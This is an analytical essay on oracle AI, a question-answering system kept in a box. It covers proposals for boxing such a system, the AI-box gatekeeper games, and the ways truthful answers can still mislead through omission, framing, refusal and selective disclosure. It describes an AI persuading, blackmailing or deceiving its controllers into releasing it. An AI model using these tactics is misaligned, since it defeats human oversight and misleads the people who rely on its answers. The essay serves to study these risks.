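# Oracle AI and the limits of persuasion: what a superintelligent question-answering system could make people believe

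## What an oracle AI is, and how its answers can mislead

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. Its designers intend its answers to be its only effect on the world. The idea comes from research on superintelligence, meaning a system that reasons and plans much better than any human, and it is one proposal for getting useful work out of such a system without letting it act. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

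An oracle needs a listener, someone who asks a question, hears the answer, forms a belief and perhaps acts on it. A system that cannot open a door may still be able to convince a listener to open it. An oracle's safety therefore depends a good deal on what its answers can make people believe, and on how well listeners can defend themselves when they know the answers come from something much cleverer than they are.

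### The proposal

The standard analysis, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compares oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. For example, a genie ordered to end malaria would do so by whatever route it found. A sovereign would act on malaria only if its own goals called for that. An oracle would only describe a way to end malaria, and people would decide whether to try it.

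The proposal includes physical confinement, or "boxing". The companion paper suggests a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), no robot arms, no control over anything with moving parts, a ring of explosives that a willing gatekeeper can set off, and a concrete bunker around everything. Crude physical precautions work better than sophisticated ones because a superintelligence might hack an elaborate electronic lock, but without limbs it cannot break down a wall.

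An oracle AI looked safer partly because it could cause harm only through its user, whereas an AI with a factory could cause harm in many ways. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also gives this as the main attraction. The paper raises the further hope that an oracle could help researchers solve the technical problems of building safe autonomous systems, so that people would have good advice before they had to take the larger risk of building them.

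The companion paper argues that groups with different values would agree more on how to build a safe oracle than on how to build a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each set out to build an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would differ wildly. If each group set out to build a safe oracle instead, they would all want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. As a rough yardstick, the paper uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Human values take a very long description and "answer accurately" seems to take a short one, so a safe oracle should be much easier to specify.

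That argument depends heavily on what "accurately" means. To be accurate in a useful sense, an answer has to be informative as well as true. Somebody who asks about an election and gets back a list of atoms has received a true answer, maybe even a complete one, but has learned nothing about the election. The oracle must select, from everything true, the small part that a person asking that question would want. The communist and the libertarian may start to disagree again over this selection when the question is about something like the effects of a minimum wage and the oracle has room for five facts out of five thousand. The agreement argument probably holds for questions with short, checkable answers, but it gets weaker for the kinds of questions people would most want to ask a superintelligence.

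The 2012 article's abstract says only that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" and remains potentially dangerous. The companion paper makes a stronger claim, calling oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, but says that boxing alone could not make a superintelligent system safe.

### Answers are actions

The most direct objection is that answering is a way of acting. A reader commenting on one early essay about oracles wrote that an oracle's advice is its actuator, the part of a machine that moves things. The reader also noted that weakening the actuator to make the oracle safer would leave it able to do less for its owner.

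*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes perfect boxing but warns that a sufficiently skilled oracle might still get its controllers to give it more power by feigning benevolence, by blackmail or bribery, or by giving answers whose subtle effects lead to its release later. The companion paper to the 2012 article adds a few risks that don't depend on a moment of release. An oracle could provide a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw that nobody detects, or the economy could come to depend so heavily on its answers that nobody would dare to turn it off. *Robust Computer Algebra* raises a similar worry even for oracles confined to mathematics, where an answer too hard for people to verify could carry out part of a plan that the user doesn't know about.

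All of this assumes that the oracle is trying to bring about some outcome. A defender of the proposal can reasonably ask why a question-answering machine would try to do that.

### Whether finding answers takes goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied to that defence in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He reports that people who reinvent the idea of an oracle usually start by claiming that it would need no goals because it would only answer questions. His argument against them is roughly as follows.

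For any hard question there are far more wrong answers than right ones. A system that reliably finds the right ones must be choosing well what information to gather, which line of reasoning to follow, and which changes to its own code would make it reason better. All these choices are means to answering the question, so the system has a goal, whether or not anyone thinks of it that way. People overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like wanting anything. They don't notice that even this simple answer depends on a brain, a watch and long practice at reading it.

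The danger is in what an oracle might do to find an answer. More computing power and more data help with almost any hard question. In the extreme case described in LessWrong's entry, an oracle works out that it could answer better by turning all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, and kills everyone in the process.

Designers can't simply add a rule that the system must have no effect on the world apart from its answers. Yudkowsky considers a version in which any other effect counts as infinitely bad. Even a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on things outside the room, and the effects of tiny disturbances can grow large over time. Every available action therefore scores minus infinity, which leaves the system no basis for choosing among them. The programmers meant "no effects that we would mind", but specifying those effects requires all the human values that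 the oracle was supposed to let them leave out.

The first half of the argument, that good answers take a great deal of selection, is hard to dispute. The second half needs another premise, because searching for a correct answer is different from searching for ways to change the world so that correct answers become easier to find. A chess program searches an enormous number of positions, but it doesn't search for ways to get its owner to buy a faster processor. Whether a superintelligent oracle's search would stay within the problem in the same way depends on how people build and train it. The essay gives a reason to worry that it wouldn't, but doesn't prove that the search must spill over. Yudkowsky claims that getting a real oracle to behave like the simple one people imagine is a large technical problem in its own right, not that nobody could build one.

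Defenders of oracle AI can best reply that a predictor can forecast the effects of its answers without having a preference among them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent and detailed version of this argument. It distinguishes predicting agents and the consequences of actions from being an agent that chooses its predictions for their consequences. The proposed system estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data, and its training never scores a prediction by what happened after someone used it. Such a system could forecast a bank run as it would an eclipse, and nothing in its training would reward a forecast for causing the run.

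Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a predictor whose answers are dangerous despite a filter on its output. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and that nothing in the training rewards them. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. One stage of the system, which labels each piece of text as either a direct observation or somebody's claim, so far exists only as a list of requirements. They also leave out harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse a well-behaved predictor. Even with those limits, their work is a serious answer to Yudkowsky, because it identifies what in training would have to supply a motive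 and proposes to remove it.

Even without that motive, an oracle's forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a share price forecast. Everyone who hears the forecast trades on it, which may make a true forecast false or a false one true. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulate a similar case with fictional companies. Once people have read the forecast, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without any forecast, plus 60% of the forecast figure. If a company on course for a profit of 6 receives a forecast of 6, it ends up with 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The correct forecast under this rule is 10.5, since 70% of 6 is 4.2, 60% of 10.5 is 6.3, and the two add up to 10.5. An oracle that aims only to be right once people have read its answer would therefore raise that company's profit by three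 quarters, even if it had no interest in the company.

### The gatekeeper games

Much of the early confidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out of a box goes back to informal games. Yudkowsky describes the first two on a web page from 2002. One person plays a confined AI, another plays the gatekeeper who can release it, and they talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out, although they had said they could not imagine being persuaded.

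He drew up the written rules after those two games. They let the gatekeeper argue, refuse without giving a reason, or drop out of character, but not stop talking. The AI player may lie and may invent the result of any test the gatekeeper asks for, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The release has to be voluntary, so a gatekeeper who types the words by accident or falls for a trick has not lost. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

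In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky reports playing three more games after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two, and stopped, which left him with three wins in five games. The companion paper to the 2012 article repeats that figure but gives the stake as $10 for every game. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention only a surprisingly high success rate.

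These games teach us little, mainly because the transcripts are secret. Without them, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to an argument about AI, to a personal appeal, to boredom, or to the thought that a reported release would make the public take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky says that he bribed nobody and used no special trick, and that he "just did it the hard way". His two expensive defeats are some evidence against collusion, because someone who had arranged his wins would be unlikely to arrange those losses too, but they don't show what happened in the other three games.

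The results are also weak evidence. Yudkowsky played the AI every time. In 2002 he chose opponents who were certain they could not be persuaded. The later ones seemed to him merely curious, and the money at stake was hundreds of times greater. If the later opponents held out better, the cause could have been the stakes, the people or chance. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

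In fairness, he was trying to refute his opponents' claim that no possible words could persuade them, not to measure a success rate, and one real release is enough for that. He kept the conversations secret because people who read the transcripts could easily say that the same lines would never have worked on them. Secrecy is a sensible way to unsettle somebody who is overconfident, but it also means that outsiders have to take the refutation on trust.

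Other people have played since, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper let the AI out. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes one in which the AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to a gatekeeper who kept checking with colleagues or explaining that the law did not allow a test. Yet during the game this gatekeeper gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 large American hospitals and to live video from people's phones. None of that counts as a win under Yudkowsky's rules, and he says explicitly that an AI player has not won even if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine. The games may therefore understate what an AI can achieve by talking, since an oracle that could get that much from its listeners would have little need to ask for its release.

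They also measure a decision made during role-play, where the players have only a bet and their pride at stake, not what anyone came to believe. Controlled studies of belief now exist, such as the four preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which randomly assigned people to talk with a human or an AI persuader.

### Five ways for an answer to mislead

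Suppose a town asks an oracle whether the dam above it can safely stay full through the spring. The dam passed an inspection two years ago, but a crack has since opened in its east wall, and the oracle has data on both. Its answer could mislead the town in several ways.

The oracle could say that the east wall has no crack when it does. A plain falsehood like this is the easiest kind to catch, because someone can look at the wall.

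It could give a long and correct account of the foundations, the spillway and the rainfall forecast, and leave out the crack. The town could check every sentence and find no errors. To find the omission, it would first have to suspect that something was missing.

If the town asks directly about the condition of the walls, the oracle could truthfully reply that they passed their last inspection. This also withholds the crack, but it leads the town to infer something false as well. People expect an answer to be relevant to their question, so the town will take the old inspection as a description of the walls today.

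The oracle could also disclose everything, including the crack, but describe the crack as ordinary settling for a structure of that age. The facts would then be undisputed, and only the interpretation would be slanted. Fact-checking would not help much, because "ordinary" is a judgement that some engineers might share.

Finally, the oracle could decline to answer. People draw conclusions from a refusal even though it contains no claim. The town may conclude that the oracle has no data, that the question touches on a secret, or that the news is too bad to give. If the oracle can predict which conclusion the town will reach, refusing is another way to choose what the town believes.

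An oracle AI cannot tell people everything it knows and still give a useful answer. It has to choose which truths to include and which to put first. The people asking have to work out whether those choices served their question or some other purpose, but they can't see what the oracle left out.

### Truthful and honest

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which people often treat as the same when they describe a well-behaved oracle. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will sincerely state falsehoods. The paper compares such a system to a company spokesperson who repeats a claim that she believes but her colleagues know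 is false.

Requiring an oracle only to be honest leaves a loophole. If training rewards a system for stating a convenient falsehood and penalises it for stating what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. Honesty is also hard to check, because checking it requires some way of telling what a machine believes, and for many systems it is unclear what that would mean. Checking truthfulness requires only comparing the statement with the world. They therefore prefer truthfulness as a public standard, and in practice a milder form of it that forbids "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

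Applied to the dam example, though, this standard rules out fairly little. It forbids denying the crack, and might forbid the remark about ordinary settling if the oracle made it with far more confidence than the evidence allowed. It allows both the omission and the reference to the old inspection, and it expressly permits silence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a wider ideal, "broad truthfulness", which would also rule out misleading people with true statements, but they doubt that anyone could define it precisely enough for a regulator to enforce.

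One proposed way to fill this gap is to ask a follow-up question, a technique called truthfulness amplification. The town can ask whether a trusted third party would judge the oracle's last answer misleading. If the last answer was misleading and the system never states falsehoods, it must either admit the problem or decline to answer, and a refusal at that moment would be hard to miss. The technique is useful, but it assumes that the system is truthful about a difficult judgement and that somebody thinks to ask.

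Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in another sense. They call a prediction honest if it is calibrated (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and was selected without regard to its effects. A system that states only what it believes is honest in the sense of *Truthful AI*, but it could still fail this standard badly by choosing which beliefs to state based on what they will make the listener do.

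### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, as used here, is any change that communication makes to a listener's belief, whether the new belief is true or false, so a geometry proof and a rumour can both persuade. Manipulation is persuasion by means that the listener would reject on seeing how they work. Writers do not agree on what manipulation means. Armstrong and O'Rourke, for example, call a news feed a weak manipulative oracle because it delivers stories that reinforce what its users already think, and they do not ask whether the users would object.

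Under the narrower definition, whether an adviser has manipulated someone doesn't depend on whether the resulting belief is false. An adviser with bad data can lead someone into error by open means. The hard cases are those in which an adviser manipulates someone into a true belief.

Suppose a man asks an oracle whether his house needs flood insurance. The annual risk of a flood is about 1 in 50, but he has heard that figure before and it has never moved him. The oracle can predict from his earlier questions that he will respond to a true story about one of his neighbours, a proud man who lost his house to a flood and now lives with his brother. It tells him the story, and he comes away taking the risk exactly as seriously as a 1 in 50 chance deserves.

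By this definition, whether the oracle manipulated him depends on how he would react to learning its whole method, including that it picked this neighbour out of hundreds because he dreads ending up as somebody's dependant. He might be glad that something finally got through to him, or he might feel handled and insist that the oracle should have stuck to the number. The same answer would then be manipulation for one listener and good teaching for another. It is also unclear whether to ask him before or after the flood. There may be no definition that avoids these difficulties. But the case does show that ending up with a correct belief doesn't prove the method was sound. This matters with an oracle because a method that works this well for the true figure of 1 in 50 would presumably work about as well for a false figure of 1 in 5.

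### How far an answer should move a listener

There is a standard account of how much a piece of evidence ought to change a belief, Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use in odds. The listener begins with a prior, which is her probability for a claim before she hears the evidence. She then asks how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. That number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, her odds once she has taken the evidence into account:

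posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the dam example, with invented numbers, an engineer in the town thinks before asking anything that there is a 20% chance the dam is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns of the crack. If 60% of unsafe dams have a crack like this and only 10% of safe ones do, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Multiplying her odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%.

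That calculation is right if she saw the crack herself. If an oracle told her about it, she has observed only the oracle's report, so she needs the likelihood ratio for the report. If the oracle reports a crack when there is one, and only then, the ratio is still 6. If it would have reported a crack in any case, because it was trying to get the reservoir drained, the ratio falls to 1, and her estimate should stay at 20% however alarming the report sounds.

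## Why selected evidence depends on what else could have been shown

People have some idea of how to treat a liar, such as an oracle that would report a crack in the dam whether or not one existed. An oracle that never states a falsehood is harder to deal with, because each fact it reports is real and seems to deserve some weight. With a large stock of facts, it could report only those that favour a single conclusion, and the listener would apparently have no good reason to resist that conclusion.

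### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, illustrates the problem with two sealed boxes at an auction, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Some signs help indicate which, but none is perfectly reliable. For instance, boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B, such as its blue stamp, its lighter weight and the shininess of box A. The arguer leaves out any signs that favour A.

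Yudkowsky compares the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs on both boxes first and then works out an 85% probability that the diamond is in B. If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number. The arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so that conclusion tells a buyer only which owner paid more. (It might tell the buyer a little else, as Yudkowsky allows, if owners with a good case are readier to hire somebody to make it.)

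In a follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, he makes the case harder. The buyer can't look at the boxes, and the law forbids the arguer to say anything false but allows them to leave things out. The box the arguer describes really does have a blue stamp, and blue stamps really are more common on boxes with diamonds. An arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the buyer believe anything if the buyer gives every such fact its full weight, but a buyer who ignores the facts altogether may throw away real information.

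### What the listener has actually observed

Yudkowsky's way out is to treat the buyer like the engineer who heard about the crack from an oracle. The buyer has observed only a report, and the likelihood ratio for that report has to allow for how the speaker chooses what to mention:

likelihood ratio = P(adviser shows this evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(adviser shows this evidence, if the claim is false)

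This is the rule for filtered evidence, meaning evidence that reached the listener because someone selected it. It is ordinary Bayes' rule applied to everything the listener knows, including that someone selected the evidence.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a biased coin. It lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the right conclusion could be almost anything. The same report supports different conclusions depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker had decided before flipping to report on those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability rises to 0.89. If the speaker would name three heads, picked at random, whenever there were at least three, the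 probability rises only to 0.59. If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 0.06.

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the money is behind door 3 with probability 2/3 and the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses. The contestant can't tell what the empty room means without some belief about how the host behaves.

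### Three facts from a pool

Much depends on the size of the evidence pool, meaning all the facts the oracle could have shown that bear on the question. A made-up example shows roughly how much.

A listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each fact in the pool favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the other facts. The oracle's goal is to make the listener believe the claim, so it shows three favourable facts whenever the pool contains at least three.

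If the pool contains only three facts, all three must be favourable. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 if the claim is true and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3.375, so the listener's probability that the claim is true rises from 0.5 to 0.77. The oracle had no other facts to choose from, so the listener learns as much as they would by looking through the pool themselves.

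If the pool contains ten facts, the oracle needs to find only three that favour the claim. It will find them 98.8% of the time if the claim is true, but also 83.3% of the time if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.19, and the listener's probability that the claim is true ends at 0.54. With a hundred facts, a false claim would have about forty in its favour, and the chance of finding fewer than three is below one in a billion billion, so being shown three favourable facts is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

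| Facts in the pool | Chance of being shown three favourable facts if the claim is true | The same chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 3.375 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.833 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 100, equally likely | 0.608 | 0.532 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The last row is for a listener who doesn't know the size of the pool and splits their belief evenly between 3 and 100. This listener should end at 0.53, which is below the midpoint of 0.77 and 0.50 (about 0.64) because three favourable facts are also evidence that the pool is large. Averaging over true and false claims, a pool of three would produce them only 14% of the time, while a pool of a hundred almost always would. The listener should therefore cut their probability for the small pool from 50% to about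 12%. Even a mild suspicion that the pool is large weakens the evidence considerably, since a listener who starts 90% sure that it is small should still end at only 0.65.

If an oracle selects facts this way, then the more it knows, the less a careful listener can learn from the facts it presents. This is slightly odd, since people would consult a superintelligence precisely because it knows so much. On most questions that people argue about, it would presumably have an enormous pool of facts to choose from.

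The oracle's reason for taking a side can matter more than any of its facts. Suppose the oracle has a hundred facts supporting a claim, and the listener thinks it equally likely that the oracle looks into the question and argues for whichever side is true, or that it would argue for this claim regardless. The oracle would then certainly support the claim if it were true, and would support it half the time if it were false. This likelihood ratio of 2 raises the listener's probability from 0.5 to 0.67. The facts themselves contribute nothing to this increase, which comes entirely from the chance that the oracle looked into the question before choosing a side.

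### A complication with graded evidence

A larger pool doesn't always weaken the evidence. In the example, a fact either favours the claim or it doesn't, but many kinds of evidence come in degrees, as exam marks do. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that selecting from this kind of evidence can help the person being persuaded. They compare a random sample with one containing only the highest results from a larger batch, whose size that person knows.

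The evaluator can correct for the upward bias in the highest result, so how widely that result scatters matters more. If a measurement has normal errors (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.59, which makes it a better guide than one measurement taken at random. With exponential errors, which produce very large values more often, the standard deviation grows from 1 to about 1.24, and the highest of ten is a worse guide. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that whether selection helps or hurts depends on the shape of the errors, and that for one particular shape it makes no difference.

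This limits the three-fact example, but it may not help an oracle's listeners much, because to make the correction they would need to know how many results the oracle had and how the errors behave.

### When nobody knows the size of the pool

Drug companies are on the other side of this problem because they can withhold trial results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study an adviser who commits to one public experiment and can then run others in private, publishing only the results they like. They cite a finding that only 40.9% of the trials due to report results to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year limit. A doctor who reads one encouraging trial often doesn't know how many others were run.

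In their model, the problem arises because the people being advised don't know how many more experiments the adviser could have run. If doctors knew that a company could run at most four more trials, the company could prove it had hidden nothing by publishing four more results, even if those trials were uninformative. If doctors don't know the limit, four results may be all there are or the best four of twenty. Under conditions that Dai and colleagues specify, the adviser then does worse than it would if it could promise to run no hidden experiments.

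Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, reaches a similar conclusion for very large datasets. The recipient can verify that the data are real more easily than that they are complete. The adviser's best strategy is to imitate an honest adviser by dropping unfavourable observations until the rest look like a complete dataset from a world in which the claim is true. For example, an oracle with 100 facts about a false claim might hold 40 that favour it and 60 that don't. If it leaves out 33 of the 60, about 60% of the remaining 67 facts are favourable, the same share that an honest oracle with 67 facts would present if the claim were true. A listener who knew that the oracle had started with 100 facts would notice that some were missing. Gao finds that selection cannot mislead a listener who knows the amount of data, and that greater uncertainty about the amount leaves more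 room for imitation.

Both results also show that a listener's uncertainty about how much evidence an adviser holds can count against advisers who hide nothing. In Gao's model, advisers with little data, or with a good case, disclose everything and still meet scepticism. An honest oracle that held only three facts, all of them favourable, would be in this position. Even if it shared all three, a listener who suspected it had chosen them from a hundred would still be right to raise their probability no higher than 0.53.

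A selected record can mislead even when it includes evidence for both sides. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) give an example in which one fifth of the available observations equal 9 and four fifths equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows 9s and an opponent shows the same number of 4s, the record averages 6.5. Every number in it is genuine, but the audience can't tell from the record how rare the 9s were. Cao and Sun assume an audience that averages what it sees, and the experiments they cite suggest that real people correct for selection, but too little.

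### Proofs, histories and forecasts

Under the rule, seeing convincing evidence should hardly move a listener who expects that it could be found for either side. If the listener thinks such evidence could exist only for a true claim, seeing it should settle the matter, however biased the person who found it. Most claims fall between these extremes, and it helps to ask what a determined searcher could have found if the claim were false.

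A checkable mathematical proof is at the decisive extreme. Suppose an oracle claims that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, and supplies a formal proof detailed enough for a simple computer program to check each step. As long as the axioms are sound, a false claim has no such proof, so the oracle couldn't find one even by searching through trillions of candidates. The listener therefore doesn't need to judge the oracle's motives or how many candidates it had to choose from.

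Relying on an oracle's proofs requires a perfect checker. If a program wrongly accepts even one bad proof in a billion, an oracle that can try trillions of candidates will find the bad proofs it accepts. A proof also covers only the theorem as written. If the oracle proves that a bridge design will carry its load in a mathematical model, an engineer still has to ask why the oracle chose that model over the others it could have used.

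A commenter on *The Bottom Line* said that the clever arguer couldn't sabotage machine-checkable proofs, but that these take a great deal of work even in mathematics. The commenter thought something similar might be possible in science if onlookers could verify the experiments, but offered no answer for "squishier topics".

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blogger describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when the blogger read other fringe writers, some almost as gifted as Velikovsky, whose theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. The blogger concluded that false arguments about ancient history sound as convincing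 as true ones, that sounding convincing is therefore no evidence, and that it is sensible to believe the professors of archaeology.

This was a good way to estimate the chance of meeting a convincing argument for something false, which listeners usually don't know. If four incompatible theories each come with a case that a reader can't answer, at least three of those cases support something false. The chance should be high for ancient history because the pool of evidence includes myths, king lists, place names and broken pottery from many cultures, and a patient searcher can find resemblances between almost any two of them.

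Some kinds of historical evidence for a false claim are much harder to find than others. If an oracle claims that sailors reached an island five centuries earlier than historians think, a handful of similar words in two languages is weak evidence, because such similarities often arise by chance. A buried settlement with dozens of hearths, all dated to the right century by independent laboratories, would be very difficult to find if the claim were false. A single early date is weaker evidence than it seems, because laboratories have dated many samples and some of the results are bound to be wrong.

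The recent past can be just as easy to search for evidence. The post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says that if nobody took precautions, an AI could plausibly convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, but probably could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The rule for filtered evidence may partly explain the difference. Among the thousands of messages and meetings from ten years of working together, a few will look like sabotage even if the adviser is perfectly loyal, but no amount of searching will find a valid proof that 1 + 1 = 3.

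Some forecasts can be checked like a proof, while others rest on selected evidence, as in the Velikovsky case. An oracle that predicts an eclipse can supply the orbital calculation, and astronomers can repeat it. An oracle that predicts a recession can point to three worrying economic indicators, but economists publish hundreds, and some of them look worrying every year. The listener also can't check the recession forecast against the outcome until it is too late to act on it.

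### Whether a listener may dismiss everything

A listener can abuse this reasoning to dismiss any argument they dislike, by saying that the adviser had an interest in the outcome and could have found something to say either way. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", meaning one that works equally well against any conclusion, and warns against it in both essays. He writes that it is still probably daytime even if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining.

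His more specific reply is that people who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and have already heard the best evidence for their own side. They know what the other side leaves out, so a new fact should count for as much as it normally would. He reserves suspicion for cases where people are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. This seems right for ordinary disputes between people, but it gives less protection against an oracle. A superintelligence may draw on facts that no human has ever collected, and then even an expert is hearing one side of an unfamiliar case.

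Blanket dismissal also has a drawback. The blogger who gave up on Velikovsky admits that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but says they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Someone who consults a superintelligence and ignores every surprising answer loses most of the benefit of asking.

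dkl9 (2023) gives a more general answer in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. Making a convincing argument for a false claim is often hard, so producing one gives the listener some evidence, even if the arguer chose the conclusion first. A car salesman can praise the paintwork of any car on the lot, but he can't easily get the buyer's own mechanic to pass a car with a cracked engine block. dkl9 adds that if people can easily make convincing arguments for falsehoods, the listener is convinced by the wrong things.

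That argument is about arguers with "ordinary resources", which an oracle might far exceed. As the adviser becomes more skilled, it can build a persuasive case for more false claims, and the likelihood ratio of "this persuaded me" falls towards 1. The dialogue *On self-deception* gives an extreme example, a book written to convince its reader of Zoroastrianism whether or not the religion is true. The reader converts. He insists that he started out very doubtful and allowed for the book's purpose, but that the evidence was strong enough to overcome his doubts. If the book would have felt equally strong had the religion been false, that strength gives him no reason to believe. He would have a much better defence if he could name a fact in the book that would be hard to explain if the religion were false, and confirm it elsewhere.

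So evidence that would be hard to find for a false claim remains strong, whoever presents it and whatever they want. Suppose that in the three-fact example the oracle still has a hundred facts and still wants the listener to believe the claim, but the listener now requires at least fifty favourable facts. An oracle could meet that requirement 98% of the time for a true claim and about 3% of the time for a false one. Meeting it is therefore about 36 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises a listener's probability from 0.5 to 0.97. Requiring sixty facts raises the ratio to nearly 13,000, but an oracle arguing for a true claim would then fall short almost half the time.

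The facts must be separate and checkable by the listener, not one fact restated sixty times. The listener also has to know roughly how many facts the oracle can choose from. If the oracle had a thousand facts instead of a hundred, a false claim would have about four hundred in its favour, so showing sixty of them would be worth nothing as evidence. People who can't tell how much an oracle knows would do better to have someone else list facts to investigate, before the oracle takes a side, and then ask for every result.

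## What an adviser's silence tells the listener

If a town asks an oracle for the results of twenty inspections and gets nineteen, it knows that one is missing and can reason about why. Economists have worked out how this reasoning should go, mostly with sellers and company managers as the advisers. They call it verifiable disclosure when an adviser can withhold facts but can't fake them. Their basic result is that the adviser ends up revealing everything under the right conditions, but these conditions are demanding and an oracle might not meet them.

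### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller must not lie about the number but may leave the label blank or write something true but vague, such as "at least three".

A buyer who sees a blank label might start by guessing that the box holds about 50 apples. Any seller with more than 50 would then do better to print the number, so blank labels would come only from boxes with 50 or fewer, and the buyer should guess about 25. That gives every seller with more than 25 a reason to print the number, and the guess keeps falling until a blank label means an empty box. Economists call this unravelling. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with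 seven apples would have written "at least seven".

Competition would produce much the same result, since sellers of full boxes would want to stand out from sellers of emptier ones. More strikingly, Grossman claims that the result also holds for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. An oracle far ahead of every other source of advice would be in a similar position. In his example, a law against lying is enough, and adding a law requiring disclosure would change nothing. If the same were true of oracles, a standard that forbade only false statements would protect people much better than it first appears to, because they would infer the crack in the dam from the oracle's failure to mention it.

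Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. Because he can always reveal everything, he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. But a buyer who understands what the salesman is doing must be right on average, so if the buyer's estimates are never too low, they can never be too high either. The buyer therefore always ends up with the estimate that the full data would have given.

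### What the argument needs

Suppose the town asks its oracle what share of the steel anchors holding the dam are still sound. Before asking, the town thinks any share from none to all is equally likely, so its estimate is 50%. The oracle wants the reservoir kept full, so it wants the town's estimate to be high. The oracle's silence unravels only if five things are true.

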